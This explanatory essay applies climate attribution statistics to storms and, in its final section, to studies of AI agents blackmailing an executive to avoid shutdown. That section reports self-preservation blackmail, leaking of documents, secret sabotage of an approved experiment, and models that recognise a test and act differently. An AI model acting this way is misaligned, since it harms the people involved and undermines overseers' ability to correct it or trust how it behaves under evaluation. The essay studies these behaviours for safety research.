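Two estimates that agree support each other only if an error in one would probably not affect the other. Suppose that n estimates each have a standard error s, and that their errors have a correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The standard error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If three estimates are each uncertain by 3 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is uncertain by 1.7 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, the average is uncertain by 2.7 points, and averaging even a very large number of similar estimates would only reduce the uncertainty to 2.5 points.

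The estimates for Boris share many sources of error. Kimutai and colleagues used 31 climate simulations. Of these, 23 came from regional models that took the weather at their edges from just six global models. The other eight came from global models, including three versions of one model and two of another. The team wrote that all the models showed an increase in rainfall, but 2 of the 31 simulations showed a decrease. Athanase's nudged simulations use an atmospheric model that is also in two of the global models Kimutai's team used. Pseudo-global-warming studies usually take their warming from climate models too. If such models simulate too little warming near the ground over central Europe, as they seem to around Valencia, all three methods could underestimate the extra rain and still agree.

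World Weather Attribution combines models with observations, but for Boris the observations had almost no influence on the result, because Kimutai and colleagues gave less weight to less certain estimates. The models gave a 6.4% increase in rainfall. The observations gave an increase of about 20%, with a range from a 24% decrease to a 91% increase. The combined estimate was a 6.5% increase. World Weather Attribution later corrected the observed increase to 10%, but the combined estimate stayed the same.

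Kimutai and colleagues also calculated a version of their estimate that gave observations and models equal weight, to allow for errors common to all the models. They set it aside because its range included a large decrease in heavy rain, which they considered contrary to basic physics. That judgement is reasonable for moisture, but it makes their estimate partly dependent on the expectation that warmer air brings heavier rain, so the estimate is not an independent test of that expectation. They also suspect that the models underestimate the change.

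Some of the agreement is more informative. Athanase's team fixed the large-scale winds and the probabilistic study did not, so their results would probably have differed if warming had a large effect on the circulation. Their similar results suggest that, in these models, changes in circulation have had little effect on such rain so far. ClimaMeter's analogues come from the weather record rather than a simulated pattern of warming, and their main weaknesses are natural variability and the small number of matches. They therefore give more independent support for an increase in rainfall, though not for its size.

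In their July 2026 report, the National Academies place more confidence in attribution results for large-scale heavy rain than in those for severe convective storms, and the estimates for Boris and Valencia fit that ranking. Boris was a large storm driven mainly by the large-scale circulation, and its regional estimates lie within a few percentage points of one another. The Valencia rain depended more on local rising air, and the estimates range from 6% to 52%. The committee recommends finer global models, periodic peer review of rapid attribution programmes, a common framework of best practice and more studies that apply several methods to the same event.

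A European project has begun to make such comparisons. In *Operational Extreme Event Monitoring and Attribution Service*, Happé, Thompson and colleagues (2026) plan to apply probabilistic methods, analogues and nudged simulations to the same heatwave, drought, fire weather and extreme rainfall. Thompson and colleagues want teams to adopt common baselines and event definitions, which would remove some of the differences found for Boris. But teams that also share a climate model or a pattern of warming will tend to agree even when they are wrong. They would learn more by studying the same days, region and amount of global warming with different models and estimates of where the warming occurred.

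## Missed effects and false alarms

World Weather Attribution relied partly on physical expectations to choose between its estimates for Storm Boris. Climate scientists have argued since 2011 about how much weight such expectations deserve. Advocates of storylines object that probabilistic studies start by assuming no human influence and so miss real effects. Opponents reply that storyline studies may find an influence in every event and so mislead people preparing for the next one.

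### Whether to start from "no influence"

Researchers running a conventional statistical test start with a null hypothesis, which they keep unless the data count strongly enough against it. In attribution, the null hypothesis is usually that human activity had no influence. They reject it only if results at least as extreme as theirs would be rare without that influence, typically occurring less than 5% of the time. This threshold limits how often they get false positives but not how often they get false negatives, which depends on the size of the effect and the amount of data.

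Trenberth (2011), in *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, proposed reversing the null hypothesis, so that scientists would assume a human influence unless somebody showed otherwise. The IPCC had called global warming "unequivocal" in 2007, and all storms now form in a warmer and moister environment. Trenberth thought that researchers who still assumed no influence were making "too many Type II errors". In one illustration, climate change shifts a bell curve up by one standard deviation. Every value is then higher than it would have been, but only about 17% are far enough from the old average to pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

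Allen (2011, *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis*) replied that human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, and that scientists need to work out which. Allen therefore wanted to keep assuming that human influence has not raised an event's probability unless the evidence suggests otherwise. In the journal's press release, which Curry (2011) reproduces, Allen also suggested testing the hypothesis that human influence raised the risk "by more than a factor of two".

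Judith Curry, the third climate scientist in the exchange, thought null hypotheses unsuitable for attribution, whether they assumed human influence or its absence. Curry's example was the IPCC's statement that greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. A test of that statement would give opposite results for shares of 51% and 49%, although the difference hardly matters. Curry preferred to debate how large the human influence is compared with natural variability.

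Trenberth recognised that the reversed null hypothesis can also be hard to disprove. Rainfall varies so much that a short record cannot rule out, for example, that human influence has increased it by 5%. Reversing the null hypothesis therefore changes what scientists conclude from weak data, but does not strengthen the data. Trenberth thought it more useful to estimate the size of the human contribution, which is close to what Curry wanted.

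### How a doubled risk can go undetected

An invented example shows how easily a test can miss a real effect. Suppose warming doubles a town's yearly chance of a flood from 0.02 to 0.04, and the town has 50 years of records from before the change and 50 from after. On average there is one flood in the first period and two in the second. A researcher compares the two counts with an exact one-sided test at the 5% level. If the first period had no floods, the researcher needs at least five in the second to reject the null hypothesis. If the first period had one, the researcher needs at least seven.

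Counts that far apart are rare even when the risk has doubled, so the test detects the doubling only about 2% of the time. If the risk had stayed at 0.02, the researcher would wrongly report an increase only about 0.1% of the time, far below the test's 5% level, because there are so few floods. To detect the doubling four times out of five, the researcher would need roughly 1,000 years of records on each side.

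Real studies usually have more power than this, partly because researchers use the whole distribution instead of counting only the extremes. Suppose the town also recorded its highest river level every year, and these levels follow a bell curve. An upward shift of 0.3 standard deviations would double the chance of a 1-in-50-year level. The researcher would detect that shift about 44% of the time by comparing the average levels in the two periods. But this comparison assumes that the most extreme years have shifted as much as the ordinary ones, which was doubtful for the Pacific Northwest heatwave.

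Climate models can supply far more data. In 10,000 simulated years of each climate, the researcher would expect 200 floods without warming and 400 with it, which gives a risk ratio of 2 with a 95% range of about 1.7 to 2.4. The National Academies noted in 2016 that researchers can in principle use models to estimate a change in probability without detecting a trend in the observations, though in most cases with lower confidence. Extra simulations reduce only the error due to chance. If the model may be wrong about the circulation, researchers have to widen the range, which may then include a risk ratio of 1, meaning no change.

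Failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. A researcher who counts floods in the invented town will miss the doubling 98% of the time, so failing to find it is almost no evidence against it. Trenberth complained that people often take such a result to mean that human influence has not increased rainfall, when the record is simply too short or too variable to tell. The confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. An interval of 0.9 to 1.1 for the risk ratio rules out a doubling, while an interval of 0.2 to 20 does not, although neither result is significant.

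### Whether storylines always find an influence

In 2016 Peter Stott and other scientists who use the probabilistic approach made the opposite complaint, in a passage that Winsberg and colleagues quote. They argued that studies of heat and moisture alone "could overstate the role of anthropogenic climate change" because they would always find such a role, even where natural variability matters much more. Stott had warned three years earlier that if scientists wrongly attribute an increased risk to climate change, people may make poor decisions about adaptation. For example, a town might spend money preparing for floods that are not becoming more common.

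The German floods of 2013 are the kind of case they had in mind, because the extra moisture implied a higher risk but the full simulations showed no change. Fixing the circulation can also make an estimate too low, as it would have for southern England in 2014. A storyline study can find no clear influence, too. Simulations of the 2010 Russian heatwave showed that the soil would have been about as dry without warming, and the estimated effect on Hurricane Florence's highest local rainfall was compatible with zero. The early overestimate for Florence did not come from holding the winds fixed.

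Researchers who take the probabilistic approach can also overstate the effect of warming, for example by using too few models. Suppose that of 30 climate models, ten simulate an increase in some region's heavy rain, ten no change and ten a decrease. If a team picks two models at random, there is a 44% chance that neither simulates a decrease. With five models, the chance is still 11%. Teams usually choose models that reproduce present-day extremes well, but such models may still respond wrongly to warming.

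The choice of event class can also mislead people. In 2018 much of Europe had months of drought and several heatwaves under recurring high pressure. World Weather Attribution analysed the hottest three days. Climate models consistently show such heat becoming more common, but their projections of persistent summer high pressure differ, and on average they show slightly less of it. A correct statement about three hot days could therefore lead people to overestimate how much more likely warming has made a whole summer like that one.

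In a study of this kind, nearly all of the change comes from added heat, as it would in a storyline study. The complaint that storylines ignore the circulation is therefore a weak reason to prefer a probabilistic study of short-term heat. It is a better reason to prefer one for rain and storms, but only if the models simulate the changes in circulation correctly.

### The exchange over priors

Mann, Lloyd and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing climate change impacts on extreme weather events*, recommended Bayesian statistics instead of conventional tests. Bayesian researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe before seeing the data, and revise it as the data arrive. The prior would let them take account of what physics already implies about heat and moisture.

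Mann and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation. Each year at each site was either active or inactive for extreme weather, like the toss of a coin. Half the years were active without climate change, and 60% or 75% with it. They generated 64 years of data at 100 sites. The conventional estimate stayed at 50% until a test at the 5% level rejected that value, and only then switched to the observed proportion. The Bayesian estimate started from a prior centred on 50% and moved with each new batch of data. After k active years out of N, it was

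(k + 2) / (N + 4)

Suppose 10 of the first 16 years are active. A fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses 23% of the time, so the conventional estimate stays at 50%. The Bayesian estimate is 12/20, or 60%. If 12 years are active, the conventional estimate rises to 75% and the Bayesian one to 70%.

When the true proportion was 60%, the test had rejected a proportion of 50% at only about half of the sites after 64 years. When the true proportion was 75%, it had rejected 50% at more than half of the sites within 16 years. The Bayesian estimates approached the true values sooner. The two methods made similar errors when there was no climate change.

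This is good evidence against waiting for statistical significance before changing an estimate, but it doesn't support assuming a human influence, because the prior was centred on no change. A conventional statistician who simply reported the observed proportion, 10/16 or about 63%, would not have waited for significance either.

According to Winsberg and colleagues, the journal commissioned a critical commentary from Peter Stott, David Karoly and Francis Zwiers. The three replied that event attribution mainly involves estimating p1 and p0, which researchers can do with conventional or Bayesian methods. They denied that conventional studies have to reject "no influence" before reporting a result. They also warned that a strong prior can dominate the conclusion.

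Suppose two researchers studying the invented town know that the yearly chance of a flood used to be 0.02, and consider only whether it has doubled or stayed the same. Before looking at the later records, one gives the doubling a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%. The records cover 50 years and include two floods, the average number if the risk has doubled. The first researcher's probability rises to 86% and the second's to 27%. Their conclusions still depend mostly on what they believed at the start, though anyone who reads both analyses can see why the conclusions differ.

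Stott, Karoly and Zwiers added that an expectation based on the whole world may be wrong for one region. Besides the decline in winter rain in southwestern Australia, they cited a record dry October in Tasmania in 2015, an unexpected increase in frost risk in parts of southern Australia, and projections of less extreme rain in parts of the subtropics. In *Climate Change Attribution*, Lloyd and Oreskes object that this argument is circular, because the examples rely on the models that storyline advocates distrust.

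That reply is convincing against the subtropical projections, but less so against the Australian rainfall and frost, because those changes have been observed. Scientists need models to attribute the changes to human activity, but not to show that a confident prior of more rain would have been wrong there.

Mann and colleagues also argued that scientists can still draw conclusions about an event when they are uncertain about the circulation. In their example, there is a 90% chance that changes in heat and moisture make an event more frequent, and a 50% chance that changes in circulation do. They put the chance of an overall increase at 70%, which is the average of the two, but the right figure depends on how large each effect could be. If the two effects are independent, with bell-curve uncertainties of equal width, the chance is about 82%. If the uncertainty about the circulation is five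 times as wide as the other, it is about 60%. Their general point holds, since both figures are above 50%, but a large enough uncertainty about the circulation would bring the chance close to 50%.

### Which mistake does more harm

Statistics cannot determine how much evidence is enough to act on. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence is never conclusive, scientists who accept or reject a hypothesis must judge how bad each possible mistake would be. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Winsberg and colleagues give the example of a natural dam that may burst and release a glacial lake within 50 years. If a concrete dam would cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of damage, it is worth building when the chance of a burst is above 10%. People who waited until they were 95% sure of a burst would leave the valley unprotected even if the chance were 90%.

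Drug regulators already start from different assumptions depending on which error they want to avoid. Lloyd and Oreskes point out that scientists assume a new drug does not work until trials show that it does, but also assume it is harmful until they have shown it to be safe. Doctors accept many false positives in cancer screening because a missed cancer can kill the patient. False alarms also harm patients by causing anxiety and sometimes leading to dangerous follow-up tests.

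Lloyd and Oreskes think that defenders of the probabilistic approach have paid too little attention to the harm done by false negatives. Allen had written that missing real effects does "no particular harm to climate scientists as a group", whereas a false alarm damages their reputation. Lloyd and Oreskes answer that experts also lose credibility when they fail to warn of a danger, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. They consider the harm to society more important than either kind of damage to reputations. Allen accepted that false negatives can do harm but, in their view, did not pursue the point.

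Stott, Karoly and Zwiers noted in their commentary that a region may invest in defences against a danger that is not growing if scientists overestimate the human influence, and may fail to build defences it needs if they underestimate it. They thought an international policymaker might reasonably assume that warming influenced an event, but a regional planner with a small budget needs evidence about that region, so no single null hypothesis suits both.

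One way to avoid choosing on other people's behalf is to report a probability and let them weigh the consequences, as another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, proposed in 1956. Winsberg and colleagues suggest that this is why advocates of the probabilistic approach regard it as more objective, but argue that reporting a probability still requires value judgements. Suppose a weather forecaster can say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 75%. Picking one number from that range favours either people who hate getting wet or people who hate carrying an umbrella. Reporting "at least 60%" is more informative but also more likely to be wrong. Someone has to decide how much confidence to give up for more information, and people who use the forecast may prefer different answers.

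Some value judgement therefore remains, though reporting the full range leaves more of the decision to the user than a plain yes or no does. The comparison also fits the two approaches only loosely, because how much evidence to demand is a separate decision from how much of the weather to hold fixed. Storyline researchers report ranges too, as Reed's team did for Florence, and World Weather Attribution gave a verdict when it called the 2021 heatwave "virtually impossible" without warming.

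### "More likely than not"

In January 2015 Oreskes argued in the New York Times that scientists were "playing dumb" on climate change by insisting on 95% confidence before accepting a causal claim. Schachtman and Mayo (2015), in *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence*, disagree about how serious her mistake was. Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer, objects that a significance level limits how often chance alone would produce a false positive, and is not a burden of proof, which is how probable a claim must be before anyone accepts it.

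Suppose the invented town had no floods in the first 50 years and four in the next 50. The exact test gives a probability of 0.059, just too high for significance. This means that if the risk had not changed, all four floods would fall in the second period 5.9% of the time. It does not mean there is a 94% probability that the risk has increased. The two researchers in the earlier example, who first put the probability of a doubling at 80% and 20%, would now put it at 96% and 61%.

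Schachtman adds that chance is often the smallest problem. A significance test does not account for poor data or a faulty model, so lowering the threshold would not make up for either. The philosopher Deborah Mayo partly defends Oreskes. Mayo thinks Oreskes was writing about an informal standard of proof for policy, where background knowledge and consequences should count. But Mayo accepts that Schachtman's criticism applies to Oreskes's comparison with refusing a bet that has a nearly 95% chance of winning.

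*Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues, 2021) compares scientific standards of proof with legal ones. The IPCC calls a result "very likely" only if its probability is at least 90%. Civil courts in the United States and Britain generally require a claim to be "more likely than not", a probability above 50%. Lloyd and colleagues want the IPCC to use the "more likely than not" category routinely, so that courts do not mistake a lack of scientific certainty for a lack of sufficient evidence.

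The standard of evidence can change the conclusion considerably. For example, Thomas Knutson and ten other scientists assessed whether human influence had made tropical cyclones more intense. By the conventional standard, they had low confidence that it had done so in any ocean basin. When they asked what the balance of evidence favoured, ten of the eleven thought the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense worldwide since the early 1980s, and eight thought human influence had contributed.

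In US injury cases, plaintiffs have met the civil standard of proof by showing that the defendant's conduct at least doubled the risk of the harm. A risk ratio above 2 means a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) above 0.5. Under Hannart and colleagues' assumptions, warming is then more likely than not a necessary cause of the event. Where warming also prevents some events, the FAR understates the probability that it was a necessary cause, so a claim could be justified even though the risk has not doubled.

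The 50% in this rule is separate from the researchers' confidence in their estimate. Researchers might be 99% sure that warming made a flood 1.5 times as likely, but the FAR would be only a third. If they were only 60% sure that the ratio was above 2, that could still be enough for a civil court.

World Weather Attribution estimated a risk ratio of 1.69 for Storm Boris's rainfall, with a 95% range from 0.88 to 3.48. If we treat that range as a bell curve of belief on a logarithmic scale, the chance that warming made such rain more likely is over 90%, and the chance that it at least doubled the likelihood is about a third. By a more-likely-than-not standard, the estimate therefore supports an increase but not a doubling, although even the increase fails a conventional significance test. These chances are only a rough guide, because treating a confidence interval as a distribution of belief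 requires a prior.

The doubling rule also treats everyone in an event class alike. If the risk ratio is 1.5, none of the victims meets the standard, even though a third of the floods would not have happened without warming. At a ratio of 3, every victim meets it, including those hit by the third of floods that would have happened anyway. The flood maps for Hurricane Harvey suit a court better because they distinguish between individual houses, though they still depend on an estimate of how much rain warming added.

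### Mann's criticism of the 2026 assessment

In *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, Mann (2026) called the National Academies' July 2026 assessment comprehensive and objective overall, but in places more tentative than the science justified. Mann's example is the resonance of large waves in the jet stream, which can hold hot or wet weather in place for days. Mann's team had found that such episodes increased over half a century from about one each summer to about three. Over the same period, the Arctic warmed rapidly and the temperature contrast between land and sea grew. Both trends favour resonance, and other studies link them to human activity. The committee nevertheless wrote that the changes "have not yet been definitively linked to anthropogenic warming".

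Mann suspects that hostile critics had made the committee too cautious, perhaps without its members realising it. A group that Mann describes as a front for the fossil fuel industry had demanded the members' emails, and Pielke had accused the National Academies of "stealth advocacy" for climate lawsuits. This is evidence that the committee was under pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure changed the wording. The committee also had a scientific reason for caution. Mann agrees that current models simulate the resonance poorly, which makes it hard to test how often it would occur without warming. A trend that coincides with a plausible mechanism is good evidence of a link, though simulating the climate with and without warming, in a model that reproduces the resonance, would provide stronger evidence.

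Mann concludes that conventional attribution studies almost certainly underestimate the effect of warming on persistent summer extremes. If so, their models are missing a change in circulation, and a storyline study that fixes the circulation would miss it too. Suppose that a certain kind of heatwave occurs only during resonance, and that warming has tripled the frequency of resonance and doubled the chance of the heatwave in each episode. The full risk ratio is 6. A storyline study would give a conditional risk ratio of 2, and a probabilistic study would also give 2 if resonance did not become more common in its model. To find the other factor of 3, researchers would need a model that reproduces the change or a long enough record of the heatwaves themselves.

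## Explaining one run of a language model that blackmails

Researchers can rerun an AI language model as often as they like, with the same input (the prompt) or a different one, whereas nobody can rerun a past summer without the greenhouse gases. A language model writes text a small piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece and normally picking one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different behaviour in different runs.

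Someone investigating misbehaviour can therefore make a rate claim, about how often a behaviour occurs across a stated class of situations, or a mechanistic claim, about what produced it in a particular case. Researchers have gathered evidence for both kinds of claim from a staged test in which a model can blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company. Alex could learn from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was going to shut Alex down and replace it at 5 p.m. that day. The researchers didn't tell the models to blackmail Johnson, but they wrote the emails so that blackmail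 looked like the only way to stop the replacement. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was unreachable, and anyone who succeeded Johnson would also have replaced Alex.

In one published run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote out its reasoning before acting. It listed five options, including accepting the shutdown and telling Johnson's wife about his affair. It then sent Johnson a message that hinted at the affair and gave him seven minutes to respond.

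The researchers varied whether the model faced a threat of replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's. In the versions with a goal conflict, the prompt gave the model an aim, such as serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. The researchers ran each model 100 times per version and used another model to classify the results. The table shows how often six of the models resorted to blackmail.

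| Model | Threat and goal conflict | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is a probabilistic study in the climate scientists' sense. The event class is blackmail on a given prompt, and for Claude Opus 4, p1 is 0.96 and p0 is 0. The estimated risk ratio is infinite, as it was in some studies of the 2021 heatwave, but here that is because the number of runs is limited. A behaviour that never appears in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, so the risk ratio is at least about 32 and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) at least 0.97.

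The same arithmetic can separate the effects of the two conditions. Adding the goal conflict to the threat multiplied Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate by only 1.1, but raised GPT-4.1's from zero to 80%. A goal conflict can also be enough to cause misbehaviour without any threat. In a related test, the researchers guaranteed each model's future and gave it a chance to leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goal. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates from 4% to 100%.

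These estimates avoid two difficulties of climate attribution. The researchers set the conditions themselves, so nothing else differs systematically between the groups, and they ran the actual system instead of a simulation of it. But the estimates cover a very narrow class of events. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave, and put the important facts so close together that they may have suggested blackmail. It knew of no such case in real use, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often models blackmail there.

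One further result is a weaker explanation than it seems. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, it blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign those statements to the runs, so whatever led the model to write "real" may also have led to the blackmail. The added instruction had a large effect. Allowing for the 13.8% of runs in which the model reached no conclusion, the overall blackmail rate was between 16% and 30%, compared with at least 86% without the instruction.

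### Lower rates in newer models

Newer Claude models almost never blackmail in this test. In *Teaching Claude why*, skybrian quotes an Anthropic announcement that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the earlier behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes science fiction about dangerous AI.

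In a test of this explanation, training a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This supports the explanation of why a model tends to blackmail, but that explanation does not show what happened in one run.

A low rate on the test also may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Models also recognise the test. The blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's safety report on Haiku 4.5, the first of the models with a perfect score. In that report, the company declined to publish full blackmail results because the model so often wrote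 that it was in a test. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 voices such suspicions much more often, but that they have had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

Researchers can still find misbehaviour in newer models by inventing new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while none of the ten other models did so in a total of 200 runs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues caution against ranking models by these rates, because they developed the scenario using only some of the models.

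### Rewriting one sentence of the reasoning

Anthropic was unsure what produced the blackmail. Models in the test often wrote sentences such as "Self-preservation is critical", but Anthropic suspected a mixture of a drive to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the sentences themselves make a difference. They used four openly available models that reason in writing before they act, and collected 20 runs from each that ended in blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they

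1. kept everything before the sentence exactly as it was
2. had the model write a new sentence and continue to the end, 100 times
3. selected the continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original
4. compared the outcomes with those that followed the original sentence.

Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. If p is the share of outcomes in a category with the original sentence and q the share after replacing it, the importance of the sentence is

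importance = sum over the categories of q × log(q / p)

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of outcomes have the same proportions, and grows as they diverge.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model blackmails in 80% of continuations, and we count only whether it blackmails, that importance corresponds to a change of about 2 or 3 percentage points (using natural logarithms). Sentences that set out a plan, such as threatening to expose the affair, had more influence. Macar and colleagues also inserted statements about self-preservation into the reasoning at various points, and this too had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

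They infer that these statements are more like rationalisations than causes, but they call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation matters. The finding is also about a type of sentence, and it comes from combining many runs, even though the method conditions on individual ones. With 100 continuations, a rate of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, which is too uncertain to detect a 3-point effect for one sentence in one run.

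### Why deleting a sentence is a weaker test

A simpler test would be to delete the sentence and see what the model does next, but the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Suppose an idea raises the chance of blackmail from 40% to 80%, and the model restates it in 90% of continuations after the deletion. The blackmail rate after deletion is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. The measured effect would be a drop of 4 percentage points, even though the idea raises the rate by 40.

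Replacing the sentence only once has the same weakness. Macar and colleagues found that all types of sentence looked about equally important when measured that way. They therefore replaced sentences repeatedly and counted how many attempts it took before the idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared most easily, after roughly one to four attempts. The figures of 0.001 to 0.003 come from continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

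Researchers could instead write a replacement by hand, but a sentence that the model would have been unlikely to produce may not affect what it writes next. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as "But is that ethical?". Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated at that point. The generated sentences also changed the final outcome much more, and some eliminated blackmail.

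Selecting continuations in which an idea never returns tends to exaggerate that idea's effect, particularly for plans. A run that ends in blackmail will usually contain a plan to blackmail somewhere in the reasoning, so discarding every continuation in which the plan returns also discards many that end in blackmail, whether or not the original sentence had any influence. The importance of planning sentences is therefore probably overstated. The finding on self-preservation is less vulnerable, because the measured effect of those sentences was close to zero even with this bias.

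### The written text as the weather

The method resembles a storyline study. The text before the chosen sentence corresponds to the circulation, which researchers hold fixed. The changed sentence corresponds to warming, and the 100 continuations correspond to the ensemble. Neither Anthropic nor Macar and colleagues use the climate scientists' terms, so the comparison is an inference from how the methods work.

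The analogy holds in some detail. AI researchers fix less of the model's reasoning when they resample from an earlier sentence, just as climate scientists fix less of the weather when they start a forecast earlier. If the researchers resample from the very beginning, they fix only the prompt, and the share of runs that end in blackmail is the ordinary rate for that prompt. Shepherd's formula also applies if the frequency of the weather pattern is replaced with the frequency of the fixed text.

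The two cases are less alike in where the fixed part comes from. Shepherd expects changes in the circulation to matter little. A language model, however, writes the fixed text itself in response to the prompt that contains the suspected cause, so we have no good reason to assume that the cause had little effect on the text.

In an invented example, the threat of replacement makes a model describe the affair as leverage in 90% of runs instead of 10%. The model blackmails in 80% of the runs where it writes this, whether or not the threat is still in the prompt, and in none of the others. The blackmail rate is therefore 72% with the threat and 8% without it, a risk ratio of 9. If a researcher fixes the passage about leverage and then removes the threat, the blackmail rate stays at 80%, a conditional risk ratio of 1. The threat's large total effect comes entirely from making that passage more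 likely, with no direct effect on blackmail.

Macar and colleagues showed something similar with real data, though on multiple-choice exam questions. They gave a model each question with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

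The hint had therefore influenced many sentences in the reasoning. The word "Wait", which these models often use when they begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. Because the text still carried the hint's effect, someone who kept most of the reasoning unchanged and removed only the hint could easily conclude that it hardly mattered.

Self-preservation might work in the same way. It could affect which emails the model discusses, or whether it treats the affair as leverage, well before the model writes any sentence about survival. Replacing that sentence leaves these earlier effects in place, so the result estimates only what the sentence adds to the preceding text, not everything that a tendency towards self-preservation might do.

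### Evidence from inside the network

A language model's written reasoning also leaves out part of its computation. The model represents the prompt and the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations, and some of what they encode never appears in words. When researchers fix the text up to some point and compare different continuations, the activations for the fixed text are the same in every one, so the comparison cannot reveal any influence those activations already carry.

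Such influences seem to arise early. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* summarises experiments from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), in which researchers translated activations into words. In a blackmail scenario, "leverage" and "fake" appeared before the model had produced any output. If the influences arise that early, replacing even the first sentence of the reasoning is too late to remove them.

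A related tool uses one model to describe an activation in whole sentences and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this to runs in which Claude did not blackmail and did not mention a test. Some descriptions still included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". But the descriptions are sometimes wrong and include details that are not in the text. An accurate description can show that the suspicion was present, but not that it prevented the blackmail.

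To show that an internal feature affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports such an experiment. Emails from the blackmail test activated an internal feature for "fake or suspicious content". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model wrote less about being in a test, and in some cases misbehaved more. This is good evidence that recognising the test sometimes restrains the model.

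*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a smaller experiment on Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed in about two thirds of runs on one prompt. The researcher looked for a pattern in the activations that distinguished runs heading for blackmail from the rest, and found no reliable pattern at the point where the reasoning first mentioned the leverage. A pattern found at the end of the reasoning ranked a random blackmail run above a random honest run 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

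Pushing the activations along this pattern barely changed the behaviour. Removing the pattern cut blackmail to zero, but only because the model produced gibberish. A different pattern, which distinguishes desperate from calm sentences, had a clearer effect. Pushing towards calm reduced blackmail from 67% to 13% while the text stayed coherent, and pushing towards desperation raised it to 80%.

With 15 runs in each condition, the reduction was from 10 cases of blackmail to 2, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The increase was from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance. The experiment also had no comparison with random patterns at that strength. At twice the strength, random patterns always made the text incoherent, whereas the push towards calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of outputs coherent. The researcher is about 80% confident in the effect, but only about 50%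 confident that emotion explains it.

If something like desperation affects whether a model blackmails, it may also make the model write about survival. Replacing the sentence about survival would then have little effect on blackmail, even though whatever produced the sentence has a large one. Similarly, holding a barometer's needle still does not prevent a storm. This is a conjecture, since Gemma 3 12B was not among the four models whose reasoning Macar's team resampled.

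### Which explanations the evidence supports

The best-supported causal claim is about the prompt. In a run where Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone under both a threat and a goal conflict, it almost certainly would not have done so with neither. The probability that these conditions were necessary is at least as high as the fraction of attributable risk (FAR), which is 0.97 or more. The FAR is estimated from many runs, but it is high enough to leave little doubt about a single one. The experiments do not show what happened between the prompt and the email.

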